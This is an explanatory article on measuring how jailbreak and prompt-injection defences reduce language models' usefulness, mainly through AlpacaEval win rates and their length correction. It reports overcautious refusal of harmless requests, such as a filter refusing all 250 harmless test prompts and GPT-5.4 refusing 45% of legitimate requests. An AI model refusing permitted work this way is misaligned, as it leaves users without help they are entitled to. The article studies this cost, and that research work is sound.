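# Measuring the utility cost of safety defences with LLM-judged win rates

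## What a safety defence can cost, and why the cost is scored by preference

Developers usually train large language models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from what its user wanted. A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to stop harmful or hijacked output. Defences can also make a model worse at ordinary, harmless work. How well a model does that work is its utility, and the drop a defence causes is the defence's utility cost.

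The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful or hijacked output. A lower rate is safer. Luo and Han (2026) point out in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that some papers average over repeated attempts, while others count a harmful goal as reached if any one of several attempts works, which always gives an equal or higher rate.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero on any of these definitions, but it is useless. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen defences on two small open models. Two of the defences reduced attack success on plainly harmful prompts to zero, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts in the test. One of the two was a filter called Prompt Guard. Luo and Han measured a utility loss of under 1% for a filter of that name on ordinary instructions, so the total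 refusal may be partly due to the settings that Mia and colleagues used, or to their harmless prompts, which were designed to resemble harmful ones.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests AI assistants on requests from fraudsters and then on legitimate counterparts of the same requests. GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks best of all the base models, but it refused 45% of the legitimate requests in Chinese and completed only 27.5%, even though it could check that they were genuine.

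A safety figure therefore needs a utility figure beside it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence and tests it on 33 models, considers the two together throughout, because a defence can improve one while worsening the other. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for the stored memory of AI agents, notes that most papers in its area report whether the defence stopped the attack, but only a few include even one utility figure.

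### Where defences act, and what each can do to an answer

Safety training changes the model itself before release, typically by fine-tuning it on refusals of harmful requests or by rewarding safe answers. Its best-known side effect is needless refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question is worded like requests it learned to refuse.

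An input filter, often a small classifier, reads incoming text before the model does and blocks whatever looks like an attack. When it blocks a harmless request by mistake, the user gets no answer, even if the model would have answered well. *The Price of Safety* cites an example from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents under prompt injection, where a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's utility on tasks with no attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

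Some defences let the request through but add to it or rewrite it. Additions can make a model more likely to refuse. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, wrapped harmless requests in the template of a defence called SAGE, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 4% to 59%. Paraphrasing a prompt can break an attack that depends on exact wording, but it can also remove details that matter in a harmless request. For example, a request for a four-line poem without the letter "e" may reach the model as a request for a short poem.

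A defence can also intervene while the model is writing. SafeDecoding uses a safety-tuned expert model to help choose the first few words of an answer. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works inside the network. It tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text, and damps one layer's contribution when the spread stays high compared with its level while the model was reading the prompt. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the spread can also stay high during harmless answers. The user may then get a vaguer or shorter answer that contains no refusal.

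The last defence is the output filter, which checks the finished answer and can withhold or revise it. PARDEN, for example, has the model repeat its own answer and uses the repetition to detect jailbreaks. A false alarm here blocks a good answer the model has already written.

Mia and colleagues tested several of these types of defence under the same conditions. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. GPT-5-mini, another language model, gave the answers to the 250 harmless prompts a quality score covering relevance, clarity and completeness. The attack success rates are for plainly harmful prompts without a jailbreak technique.

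| Defence | Where it acts | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.7% | 2.4% | 67.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Input filter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 1.0% | 4.8% | 74.4% |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the prompt | 10.4% | 18.8% | 28.5% |
| SafeDecoding | During generation | 4.2% | 15.6% | 40.5% |
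| PARDEN | Output filter | 44.3% | 50.0% | 6.4% |

In the paraphrase row, refusals account for less than a fifth of the prompts, yet quality fell by more than half. Even if every refusal scored zero, the remaining answers would average only about 35%, roughly half the undefended level, so most of the loss comes from prompts that did get an answer. SafeDecoding shows something similar, and the system's average token count (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) dropped from 2,286 to 610 per request.

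Some defences did not trade helpfulness for safety. Self-Reminder improved both on this model, apart from a few extra refusals. PARDEN let through far more harmful answers than no defence at all, which looks like a malfunction with Qwen. The results also vary a good deal by model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the second model in the study, SafeDecoding barely changed response quality (67.9% before, 67.3% after), while Self-Reminder raised refusals from 8% to 22%.

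### Why accuracy tests miss much of the harm

The simplest utility test is a multiple-choice exam, where a program checks the model's chosen letter against a key. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, grant that such tests are easy to run and to trust, but a program can't check answers to open-ended requests this way. Much of the harm described in the last few paragraphs would never show up in an exam. A model that has become curt or evasive can still pick the right letter. Exams rarely include two-part requests, so they would rarely expose a model that now ignores the second half of one. Physics questions may seldom trigger a filter that reacts to words like "kill" or "password". Accuracy is still worth reporting because it catches a defence that damages the model's knowledge or reasoning, but it covers a narrow part of what users ask for.

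Open-ended questions have no answer key because they have no single correct answer. Software can measure how much an answer overlaps with a stored reference answer, which may work well enough for translation. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues give an example where this method fails. Someone asks for a weekend activity, the reference answer suggests sport, and the model suggests dinner with friends. The model's answer is good but scores close to zero. In their other example, about smelly gym shoes, one reply gives two sentences of advice and another gives a long list of steps, and a sensible reader could prefer either.

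Even without an answer key, an evaluator can still compare two answers and judge which one serves the request better. Until recently the evaluator had to be a person, and human judgements are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, the most widely known tool for automating such comparisons, 1,000 human comparisons cost 300 dollars, with crowd-workers paid 21 dollars an hour, and take about ten hours of work. Most of the GPT-4-class judges it lists cost between 4 and 14 dollars for the same number of comparisons, and the tool's original GPT-4 judge took about 24 minutes.

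These costs grow quickly in research on defences because each combination of defence and model needs its own run. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, so testing fifteen defences on three models, roughly the scale at which Luo and Han began, takes about 36,000 comparisons. At the prices above, human annotation would cost nearly 11,000 dollars and take 370 hours, while the original GPT-4 judge would cost about 500 dollars. Researchers have to pay again each time they adjust a defence. Dubois and colleagues treat the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, as the best human standard available, but they rule it out for development work because live voting costs too much to repeat after every change.

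### The LLM judge, the reference and the win rate

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. In AlpacaEval, the judge sees an instruction and two answers to it, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed reference set that another model wrote in advance. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the tested model's answers over the reference answers, from 0 to 100%, with 50% meaning parity. To estimate the utility cost of a defence, a researcher measures the model's win rate with and without the defence and takes the difference.

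Defence papers often use a language model both to compare answers and to decide whether an attack succeeded, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Luo and Han, for example, send the output of attacks to a judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They send the answers to ordinary instructions to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and only its judgements produce a win rate.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues object to relative scores in general because a model's rank doesn't show how often it makes things up or how much of a question it covers. They prefer to have each answer rated from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Their objection is weaker when the goal is to measure what a defence changed, since that already requires a comparison. But a win rate combines every kind of harm into one number, so readers can't tell from it alone whether a drop of a few points came from a batch of flat refusals or from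 every answer becoming slightly less thorough.

### From AlpacaFarm to the defence papers of 2026

AlpacaEval grew out of 2023 work at Stanford University on Alpaca, an instruction-following model, and AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on learning from human feedback. Its developers simplified AlpacaFarm's evaluation set and checked their automatic judges against 20,000 human preferences. In the first version, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the reference model, and replaced the judge's either-or verdict with a probability.

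AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two answers from the start, because judges tend to favour whichever they see first. They did not correct for length, since their human annotators also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard, a model's builders could raise its rank by making its answers longer. To address this, Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024, and it became the default. It uses regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

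Defence researchers were still using win rates in the autumn of 2026. Luo and Han define utility as the length-controlled win rate and discard defences that lower it too far. Dang and colleagues report an AlpacaEval win rate for general instruction following, along with two tests of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that usually resemble harmful ones. Not all researchers use win rates, and Mia and colleagues use direct grading instead.

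*AlpacaEval*'s developers describe it as a quick and cheap proxy for use while a model is in development. They write that it "should not replace human evaluation in high-stake decision-making", such as releasing a model, partly because its instructions may not represent advanced use and automatic judges can favour style over factual accuracy. They also warn that it "does not measure the risks that a model could cause". A high win rate is therefore no evidence of safety, and a defence paper has to rely on the attack success rate alone to show safety. The developers acknowledge, too, that agreement between the judges and human annotators does not establish that a win rate against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

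## How an AlpacaEval win rate is computed

AlpacaEval consists of 805 fixed instructions, a stored reference answer to each, and software that runs the judge. The instructions come from five earlier collections: self-instruct, Open Assistant, Vicuna, Koala and hh-rlhf. Most are short. They average 165 characters and range from 12 to 1,917, according to EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0*, the guide to one evaluation library's copy of the benchmark. One asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. Dubois and colleagues describe the set as representative of what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, and *AlpacaEval* reports that win rates on the set closely track win rates on real requests from that demo (an R² of 0.97).

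### From an instruction to a verdict

The researcher first runs the model on every instruction and saves one answer to each. The software only needs a file of instructions and answers, so it can score any system that returns text, including a model with filters. When a filter blocks a request, the researcher has to choose what to save, perhaps an empty answer or a standard refusal message. Generation settings also affect the answers. Luo and Han set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. The model then picks the most likely token every time, so a repeated run should give nearly the same answers.

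The software pairs each answer with the reference answer to the same instruction. Everyone who uses the default set compares against the same text.

The software then randomises the order in which the judge sees the two answers, but it derives the random choice from the instruction. The undefended and defended models' answers to a given question therefore appear in the same position, which makes a before-and-after comparison fairer.

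The software then puts the instruction and both answers into the judge prompt. Version 1 uses GPT-4 at temperature zero to rank the two answers by preference, with no worked examples in the prompt. The developers borrowed the ranking format from an earlier evaluator, Aviary, and edited the wording to weaken the judge's preference for long answers. The prompt gives the answers temporary labels, and the software later matches each label to its model.

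AlpacaEval records the judge's verdict as a number from 1 to 2, where 1 means the judge preferred the reference and 2 means it preferred the tested model. Subtracting 1 gives a score from 0 to 1. One line of the documentation assigns that score to the reference answer instead, which contradicts the project's formula and could confuse anyone who works with the raw files. If the software can't parse the judge's reply, it records a missing value.

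AlpacaEval also saves every verdict on disk. When the same instruction comes up again with the same two answers, it reuses the saved verdict instead of calling the judge again. This saves money and is particularly useful for testing filters. If a filter blocks 25 of the 805 requests and passes the rest unchanged, and the model gives the same answers as before to those 780, their verdicts are reused. Any change in the win rate must then come from the 25 blocked requests.

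If the tested model's answer is identical to the reference, each side gets half a win. The win rate is the average of all the scores, times 100.

### Version 1 and version 2

The original release and version 2.0, which came out in January 2024, follow the same steps but use different components. The last two rows give the uncorrected win rates of two leaderboard entries that appear in both versions.

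| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's reply | A ranking of the two answers | A single token |
| Score for one instruction | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Win rate of Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

GPT-4's win rate fell 72 points between versions because the developers replaced a weak reference with a strong one to make the test harder, and changed the judge at the same time. They say a version 2 run costs under 10 dollars and takes under three minutes.

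Version 2 can record a continuous score because the judge replies with a single token, the label of the answer it judges better. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers can request these probabilities along with the chosen token. If the judge gives the tested model's label a probability of 0.7 and the reference's label 0.3, the software records 0.7, whereas version 1 would have recorded a win.

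A yes-or-no verdict scores a narrow win and a clear win the same. Suppose a defence makes an answer a little vaguer, and the judge's probability for it falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The continuous score drops by 0.1, but the binary score doesn't change because the answer loses both times. Binary scoring can also exaggerate small changes, since a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a full win into a full loss. The probability reflects only the judge's preference, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of people would prefer the answer.

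### The formula and its two properties

Dubois and colleagues write the win rate of a model *m* over a reference model *b* as an average. With *N* instructions it comes to:

win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 × (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(answer of *m*, answer of *b*, instruction)

Here *f* is the judge's score for one instruction, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all *N* instructions.

Under this formula, a model scores 50% against itself, because identical answers get half a win each and every term is 0.5. The version 1 leaderboard lists text-davinci-003 at 50.0 with a standard error of 0.0 because the entry compares the stored answers with themselves. If someone reran the reference model and got different wording, the result would be near 50% but probably not exactly 50%.

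The win rate is also symmetric. Swapping the model and the baseline gives 100 minus the original score, because the two answers' shares of the preference add up to 100%. If the judge favours the answer shown first, symmetry holds on average over random orders but may fail for a single pair.

Both properties make a win rate easier to read, and Dubois and colleagues required their length correction to preserve them.

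### A worked example

Take five harmless instructions and a model that scores as follows before and after its developer adds a defence. The numbers are invented.

| Instruction | Undefended | Defended | What the defence did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name actors who started on Broadway | 0.40 | 0.40 | Nothing |
| Explain how to kill a frozen program | 0.45 | 0.02 | Caused a refusal |
| Write an email declining an invitation | 0.60 | 0.52 | Made the answer slightly stiffer |
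| Scale a recipe from four people to six | 0.30 | 0.30 | Nothing |
| Give the capital of Australia in one word | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing; the answer matches the reference |
| Win rate | 45.0% | 34.8% | |

The undefended scores add up to 2.25, which divided by 5 gives a win rate of 45.0%. The defended scores add up to 1.74, which gives 34.8%. The utility cost is the difference, 10.2 points. The refusal accounts for 8.6 points and the stiffer email for the other 1.6. The reference's win rate against the defended model would be 65.2%.

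With binary verdicts, the same answers would show no loss of utility. Both before and after the defence, the model loses on Broadway, the frozen program and the recipe, wins on the email and ties on Australia, which gives 1.5 wins out of 5, or 30%. The binary win rate stays the same because the refusal replaced an answer that was already losing narrowly. If that answer had scored 0.55, the binary win rate would have fallen by 20 points.

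Each instruction has much less weight in the full set, so a refusal like the one above would lower the win rate by only 0.05 points. It would take about 19 such refusals to lower it by one point. Sampling error determines whether a change that small can be distinguished from chance.

### One name for many measurements

An AlpacaEval win rate depends on the judge, the reference and the set of instructions, and researchers can replace any of them and still call the result AlpacaEval. Luo and Han, for instance, use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, citing its efficiency and its agreement with people. Llama judges are also attractive because they are cheap. The AlpacaEval developers list one built on the slightly older Llama 3 70B at $0.40 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $13.60 for their original GPT-4 judge.

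Changing the judge changes the scores even when everything else stays the same. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same models against the same GPT-4 Turbo reference. Each row below gives one judge's length-controlled win rates for four tested models:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
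| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, which is reassuring for a leaderboard, but the gaps between scores vary a lot by judge. This matters for measuring utility cost, which is a difference between two scores. GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10.9 points with one judge, 3.8 with another and 5.4 with the third. If GPT-4 were the undefended model and GPT-3.5 Turbo the defended one, the estimated utility cost would be nearly three times as large with the first judge as with the second.

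The judge's prompt also affects the win rate. The AlpacaEval developers tested several earlier evaluators that all used GPT-4. The Vicuna project's evaluator has GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 and picks the one with the higher score. AlpacaFarm's has GPT-4 choose the better answer directly, with five comparisons in one prompt. When the two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, the Vicuna evaluator chose the longer one 74% of the time and AlpacaFarm's 60%. A defence that shortens answers could therefore appear to reduce utility more when measured with the Vicuna evaluator.

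AlpacaFarm capped answers at 300 tokens. AlpacaEval's developers raised the cap to 2,000, so they had to regenerate the text-davinci-003 reference answers. They warn that this makes results from the two not comparable, even on instructions they left unchanged.

The win rate also depends on the software used. EvalScope offers AlpacaEval 2.0 but doesn't support the length-controlled win rate, which is the official default. Length control raises GPT-4's win rate by 14.5 points, from 23.6% to 38.1%. A win rate labelled only "AlpacaEval 2.0" in a paper could be either the uncorrected or the length-controlled figure.

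Saying that a study used the default settings doesn't help much either. The official documentation recommends one judge configuration as the version 2 default, while the help text for the package's commands lists a different one, along with the old text-davinci-003 reference answers. The release notes for AlpacaEval 0.6.2 include a fix titled "revert to GPT4 preview 1106", which suggests that an earlier release used a different model.

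Luo and Han report a length-controlled win rate of 73.3% for undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On the official leaderboard of March 2024, the best model apart from the reference was Claude 3 Opus, with 40.4%. The small model is probably not that much better than Claude 3 Opus. More likely, Luo and Han used a weaker reference model or a judge that gives higher win rates. Their description of the experiments doesn't name the reference model, so the paper's text can't settle the question, but their released code may.

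### Whether the original judges still run

The reference answers are saved text, so anyone can still compare against them even though OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the model that wrote them, in January 2024. But a judge has to run again for every new answer, and AlpacaEval's original judges were commercial models that only OpenAI could keep running.

The version 2 judge is the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for it, 26 March and 23 October 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the model had disappeared on the earlier date. The 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, version 1's judge, had shutdown dates on the same two days. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed any of these models among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with all of them having been shut down. Some developers may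 be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but most researchers can no longer use OpenAI's standard service to score new answers with either version's original judge.

Secondary sources agree that little has happened in the AlpacaEval project since 2024, though they differ slightly on when work stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last code change on 27 December 2024. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from an AI software vendor, gives the same date for the last leaderboard update and adds that the project gained a GPT-4.1 judge option in August 2025. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a 2026 directory listing, labels the repository stale and dates its last change to about a year earlier. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which would end that judge option.

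Calling a retired judge model directly produces an error message, but an intermediary service can hide the change. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make, tells customers that requests for gpt-4-1106-preview will go to GPT-4.1 automatically, and that existing set-ups may still display the old name. A researcher who ran comparisons through a service like this could unknowingly report the wrong judge. With caching switched on, the results might even mix old verdicts from gpt-4-1106-preview with new ones from GPT-4.1.

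An open model such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct avoids most of this because researchers can keep their own copy, which seems a better reason to choose it than the price.

### What a report has to disclose

To reproduce a win rate, another researcher needs to know:

- the judge's exact version, who hosted it, the date of the run, and its temperature and seed
- the full judge prompt, and whether the score comes from a binary verdict, token probabilities or separate grades
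- which model wrote the reference answers, and which stored set the study used
- whether the study used all 805 instructions, and how many verdicts the software failed to parse
- the tested model's generation settings, and the text saved when a defence blocked a request
- the version of the evaluation software, and whether the win rate is length-controlled
- whether the stated cost is in points or in per cent of the undefended score

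In the worked example, the drop from 45.0% to 34.8% is 10.2 points, or a relative reduction of 22.7%. Luo and Han report utility changes as percentages of the undefended score, averaged over three models, so their figures look larger than the same changes would in points.

Publishing the answers and verdicts as files is better still. The AlpacaEval project asks contributors to its leaderboard for both, so researchers can still recompute old scores without the judge, but they can't add a new defence with a comparable score without it.

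Scores from different set-ups don't share a scale, so a defended model at 60% in one paper may be more useful than one at 70% in another. Subtracting each paper's undefended score only partly solves this, because the size of a difference also depends on the judge and the reference. The most reliable comparison is between defences that one team tested on the same model with the same judge, reference and prompt. Even then, a universal limit on acceptable utility loss is hard to justify. Luo and Han considered rejecting any defence that lowered utility by more than 10%, but they ranked the defences against each other instead because AlpacaEval measures relative quality rather than absolute usefulness.

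## Correcting the win rate for answer length

The average described above is the raw win rate. The length-controlled win rate adjusts the same verdicts for answer length. Defences often shorten answers, by causing refusals or making a model more guarded, so the choice of score can greatly change the measured loss of utility.

### How far length moved the raw score

Dubois and colleagues measured how length affects the win rate by adding one sentence to the tested model's prompt. The sentence asked either for as much detail as possible or for the most concise answer that still gave all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo normally scores 50% because the reference answers are its own. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. The verbose prompt also raised the win rates of weaker models. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that the June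 2023 version of GPT-4 scored at its usual length.

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge's preference for them isn't automatically a fault. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from content. When they pasted each GPT-4 Turbo answer three times in a row, the win rate fell below 50%, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost as well. They conclude that the judge mostly rewards the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, human judges also favoured longer responses, by 12.9% compared with 17.3% for LLM judges.

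The bias also depends on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five newer judges 50 pairs, each an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. The bias score was the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, margins of only two and six pairs. In a separate test where the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

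*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a far smaller bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tests on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat models. It also warns against generalising from one judge prompt and one way of measuring length. The results probably differ because Soumik built the pairs to isolate padding. Llama 3.3 70B, the most biased judge in Soumik's test, is closely related to the judge Luo and Han use to score defences.

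### The regression behind the corrected score

The correction starts from a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the tested model's answers had been as long as the reference answers? Nobody can observe this directly, because rewriting an answer to a new length changes its content too. Dubois and colleagues instead use a regression to estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts, and then remove that contribution. Their formula for the probability that the judge prefers the answer of model *m* to the answer of reference model *b* on instruction *x* is:

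probability = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(*d* / *s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number *z* into a probability. A *z* of zero gives 50%, and a positive *z* gives a higher probability, which favours the tested model.

θ_m − θ_b is the model term. It is one number for how good the tested model is relative to the reference model, and it is the same for every instruction.

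The length term uses the ratio *d*/*s*, where *d* is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the reference answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences over all the instructions. The tanh function maps this ratio to a value between −1 and 1, so extra length has diminishing returns. The value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length goes with winning for this model.

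In the last term, γ_x measures how hard instruction *x* is for the reference model, which might, for example, be much better at coding than at anything else. The ψ difference sets how much that difficulty matters for the tested model. This term accounts for variation that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise; it isn't there to remove a bias.

All three terms are zero when a model's answers are compared with themselves, and they change sign when the two models swap places. As with the raw win rate, a model's corrected win rate against itself is therefore 50%, and two models' corrected win rates against each other add up to 100%.

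Fitting takes two stages. Dubois and colleagues first estimated the 805 difficulty values from the verdicts on all the leaderboard's models, more than 120 of them, with the ψ difference fixed at 1. For each model they then fitted only θ, φ and ψ to that model's own verdicts and reused the stored difficulties, so a new entry doesn't change anyone's old score. They use cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to avoid overfitting. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero, compute the probability for each instruction, and average:

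length-controlled win rate = 100 × (1/*N*) × Σ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

This procedure fits the undefended and defended models separately, so the size of the length correction can differ between them. The stored difficulty values were estimated with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference, so a study that changes either one would strictly need new values. Estimating those requires verdicts on many models.

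### A worked case

This example uses invented numbers and sets the instruction term to zero for simplicity. Suppose the model term is −0.4, so the judge would mildly prefer the reference at equal length. The tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference answers, and φ is 0.71. Length then contributes 0.71 × 0.76 = 0.54, which brings the total to 0.14. The logistic function turns this into a raw score of 53.5%. Without the length contribution, the total is −0.4 and the corrected score is 40.1%, which puts the model behind the reference instead of ahead of it.

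Now suppose a defence changes only the length of the same model's answers, making them one standard deviation shorter than the reference answers. The total becomes −0.4 − 0.54 = −0.94, and the raw score drops by 25 points to 28.1%. The corrected score stays at 40.1%, so after correction the defence causes no measured loss of utility.

### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues applied the regression to the answers from their prompting experiment. The table covers four of the six models. Each cell gives the raw score, then the corrected one:

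| Model | Asked to be concise | Usual prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to about 10. Across the experiment, the standard deviation between the three prompts, normalised for the size of the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. Asking for detail no longer raises scores much, although asking for brevity still lowers most models' scores somewhat.

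The correction also brought the leaderboard's order closer to that of human votes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with the reference's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Most of the models that fell the most were open models tuned on preference data, which fits the suspicion that their builders had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

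### Where the correction goes wrong

A regression can show that short answers lose, but not whether they lose because they are short or because they are bad. Dubois and colleagues tested this weakness by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate of this set was 3.7%. The regression without a penalty on φ raised it to 25.9%, because every full-length answer was good and every short one lost, so length alone could account for the losses.

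The official version adds a weak penalty on φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for the remainder. That lowered the tampered score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The length-balanced win rate, an alternative that averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately, was far more vulnerable, gaining 40.8 points from the same tampering. Dividing the raw score by a function of the average length difference limited the gain to 3.6 points, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate.

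Similar problems can occur without tampering. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs both long and short answers from each model, a condition called positivity in statistics, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. If a model always writes more than the reference, the data can't show how good its answers would be at the reference's length. The paper suggests this may be true of one of its own models, which wrote 1,883 more characters per answer after fine-tuning and got a surprisingly high corrected score.

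Ordinary length instructions can also move the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. When they varied the limits, its corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. They argue that many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. They propose writing a word limit into each instruction and counting any answer over the limit as a loss.

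The most direct challenge comes from a human study by Hu and colleagues. People compared three versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the standard reference answers:

| Version of the answers | Human win rate | Raw judge | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Prompted for detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

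The raw score is within about five points of the human result in every row, while the corrected score is off by as much as 24. The corrected score is therefore a poor guide to what people would choose between the answers they actually receive. It is meant to estimate a comparison at equal length, though, and people judged the answers at their actual lengths, so the gap doesn't show that the regression estimated this badly. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption.

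### Replacements, and continued use

Hu and colleagues propose matching answer lengths before the comparison instead of adjusting the win rate afterwards. Their method, AdapAlpaca, uses five sets of reference answers by GPT-4 Turbo, each covering a 200-word band, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. It compares each tested answer with a reference from the same band. With these references, the judge's win rates for the same three versions were within about one point of the human win rates.

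This design should suit refusals fairly well, since the judge would compare a 20-word refusal with a short but genuine answer, and the refusal would lose on content. It is less suited to a defence that shortens answers enough to move them into another band. The judge would then compare the defended and undefended models with different references, and part of the measured change would come from the difference in references.

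A more general approach drops the length term. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's win rates with a small set of comparisons that people have labelled. The method reduced the error for all six models tested, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Chatbot Arena votes as the truth and a tenth of the data used for calibration. It could in principle correct for how the judge treats refusals as well as for length, if the labelled sample contained enough refusals.

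None of these has replaced the original. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the three-term regression to evaluate personalised answers. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports the official corrected score beside the raw one.

### What this implies for defences

None of the studies above fitted the regression to a model with a safety defence, so the rest of this argument is inference. Refusals are usually short and usually lose, so if a defended model refuses some harmless requests, its answers somewhat resemble the tampered answers in the truncation test. Part of the resulting drop in win rate may end up in the length term, which the correction removes.

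An extreme example with invented numbers shows how the length correction could hide the entire cost of a defence. A model's answers are always as long as the reference answers and win 40% of the time. A defence makes it refuse a tenth of the requests, and each refusal scores 1%, so the raw win rate falls by 3.9 points, from 40.0% to 36.1%. The refusals are the only short answers, so if the regression has no penalty and no instruction term, the best fit attributes the whole difference to length, with φ at about 4.2. Setting the length term to zero then returns the corrected win rate to 40.0%, and the defence appears to have no cost.

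The problem should be less severe with real data. The official penalty on φ shifts some of the loss back into the model term, and a real model also writes short answers that win, such as the name of a capital city, which weakens the link between shortness and losing. But the penalty only partly fixed the truncation test, and the positivity problem applies here too, since the regression can't estimate how a long refusal would fare if the model never writes one. The corrected score will therefore probably understate the utility lost to refusals, especially when refusals are common and very short. The worst case would be a filter whose blocked requests are recorded as empty answers.

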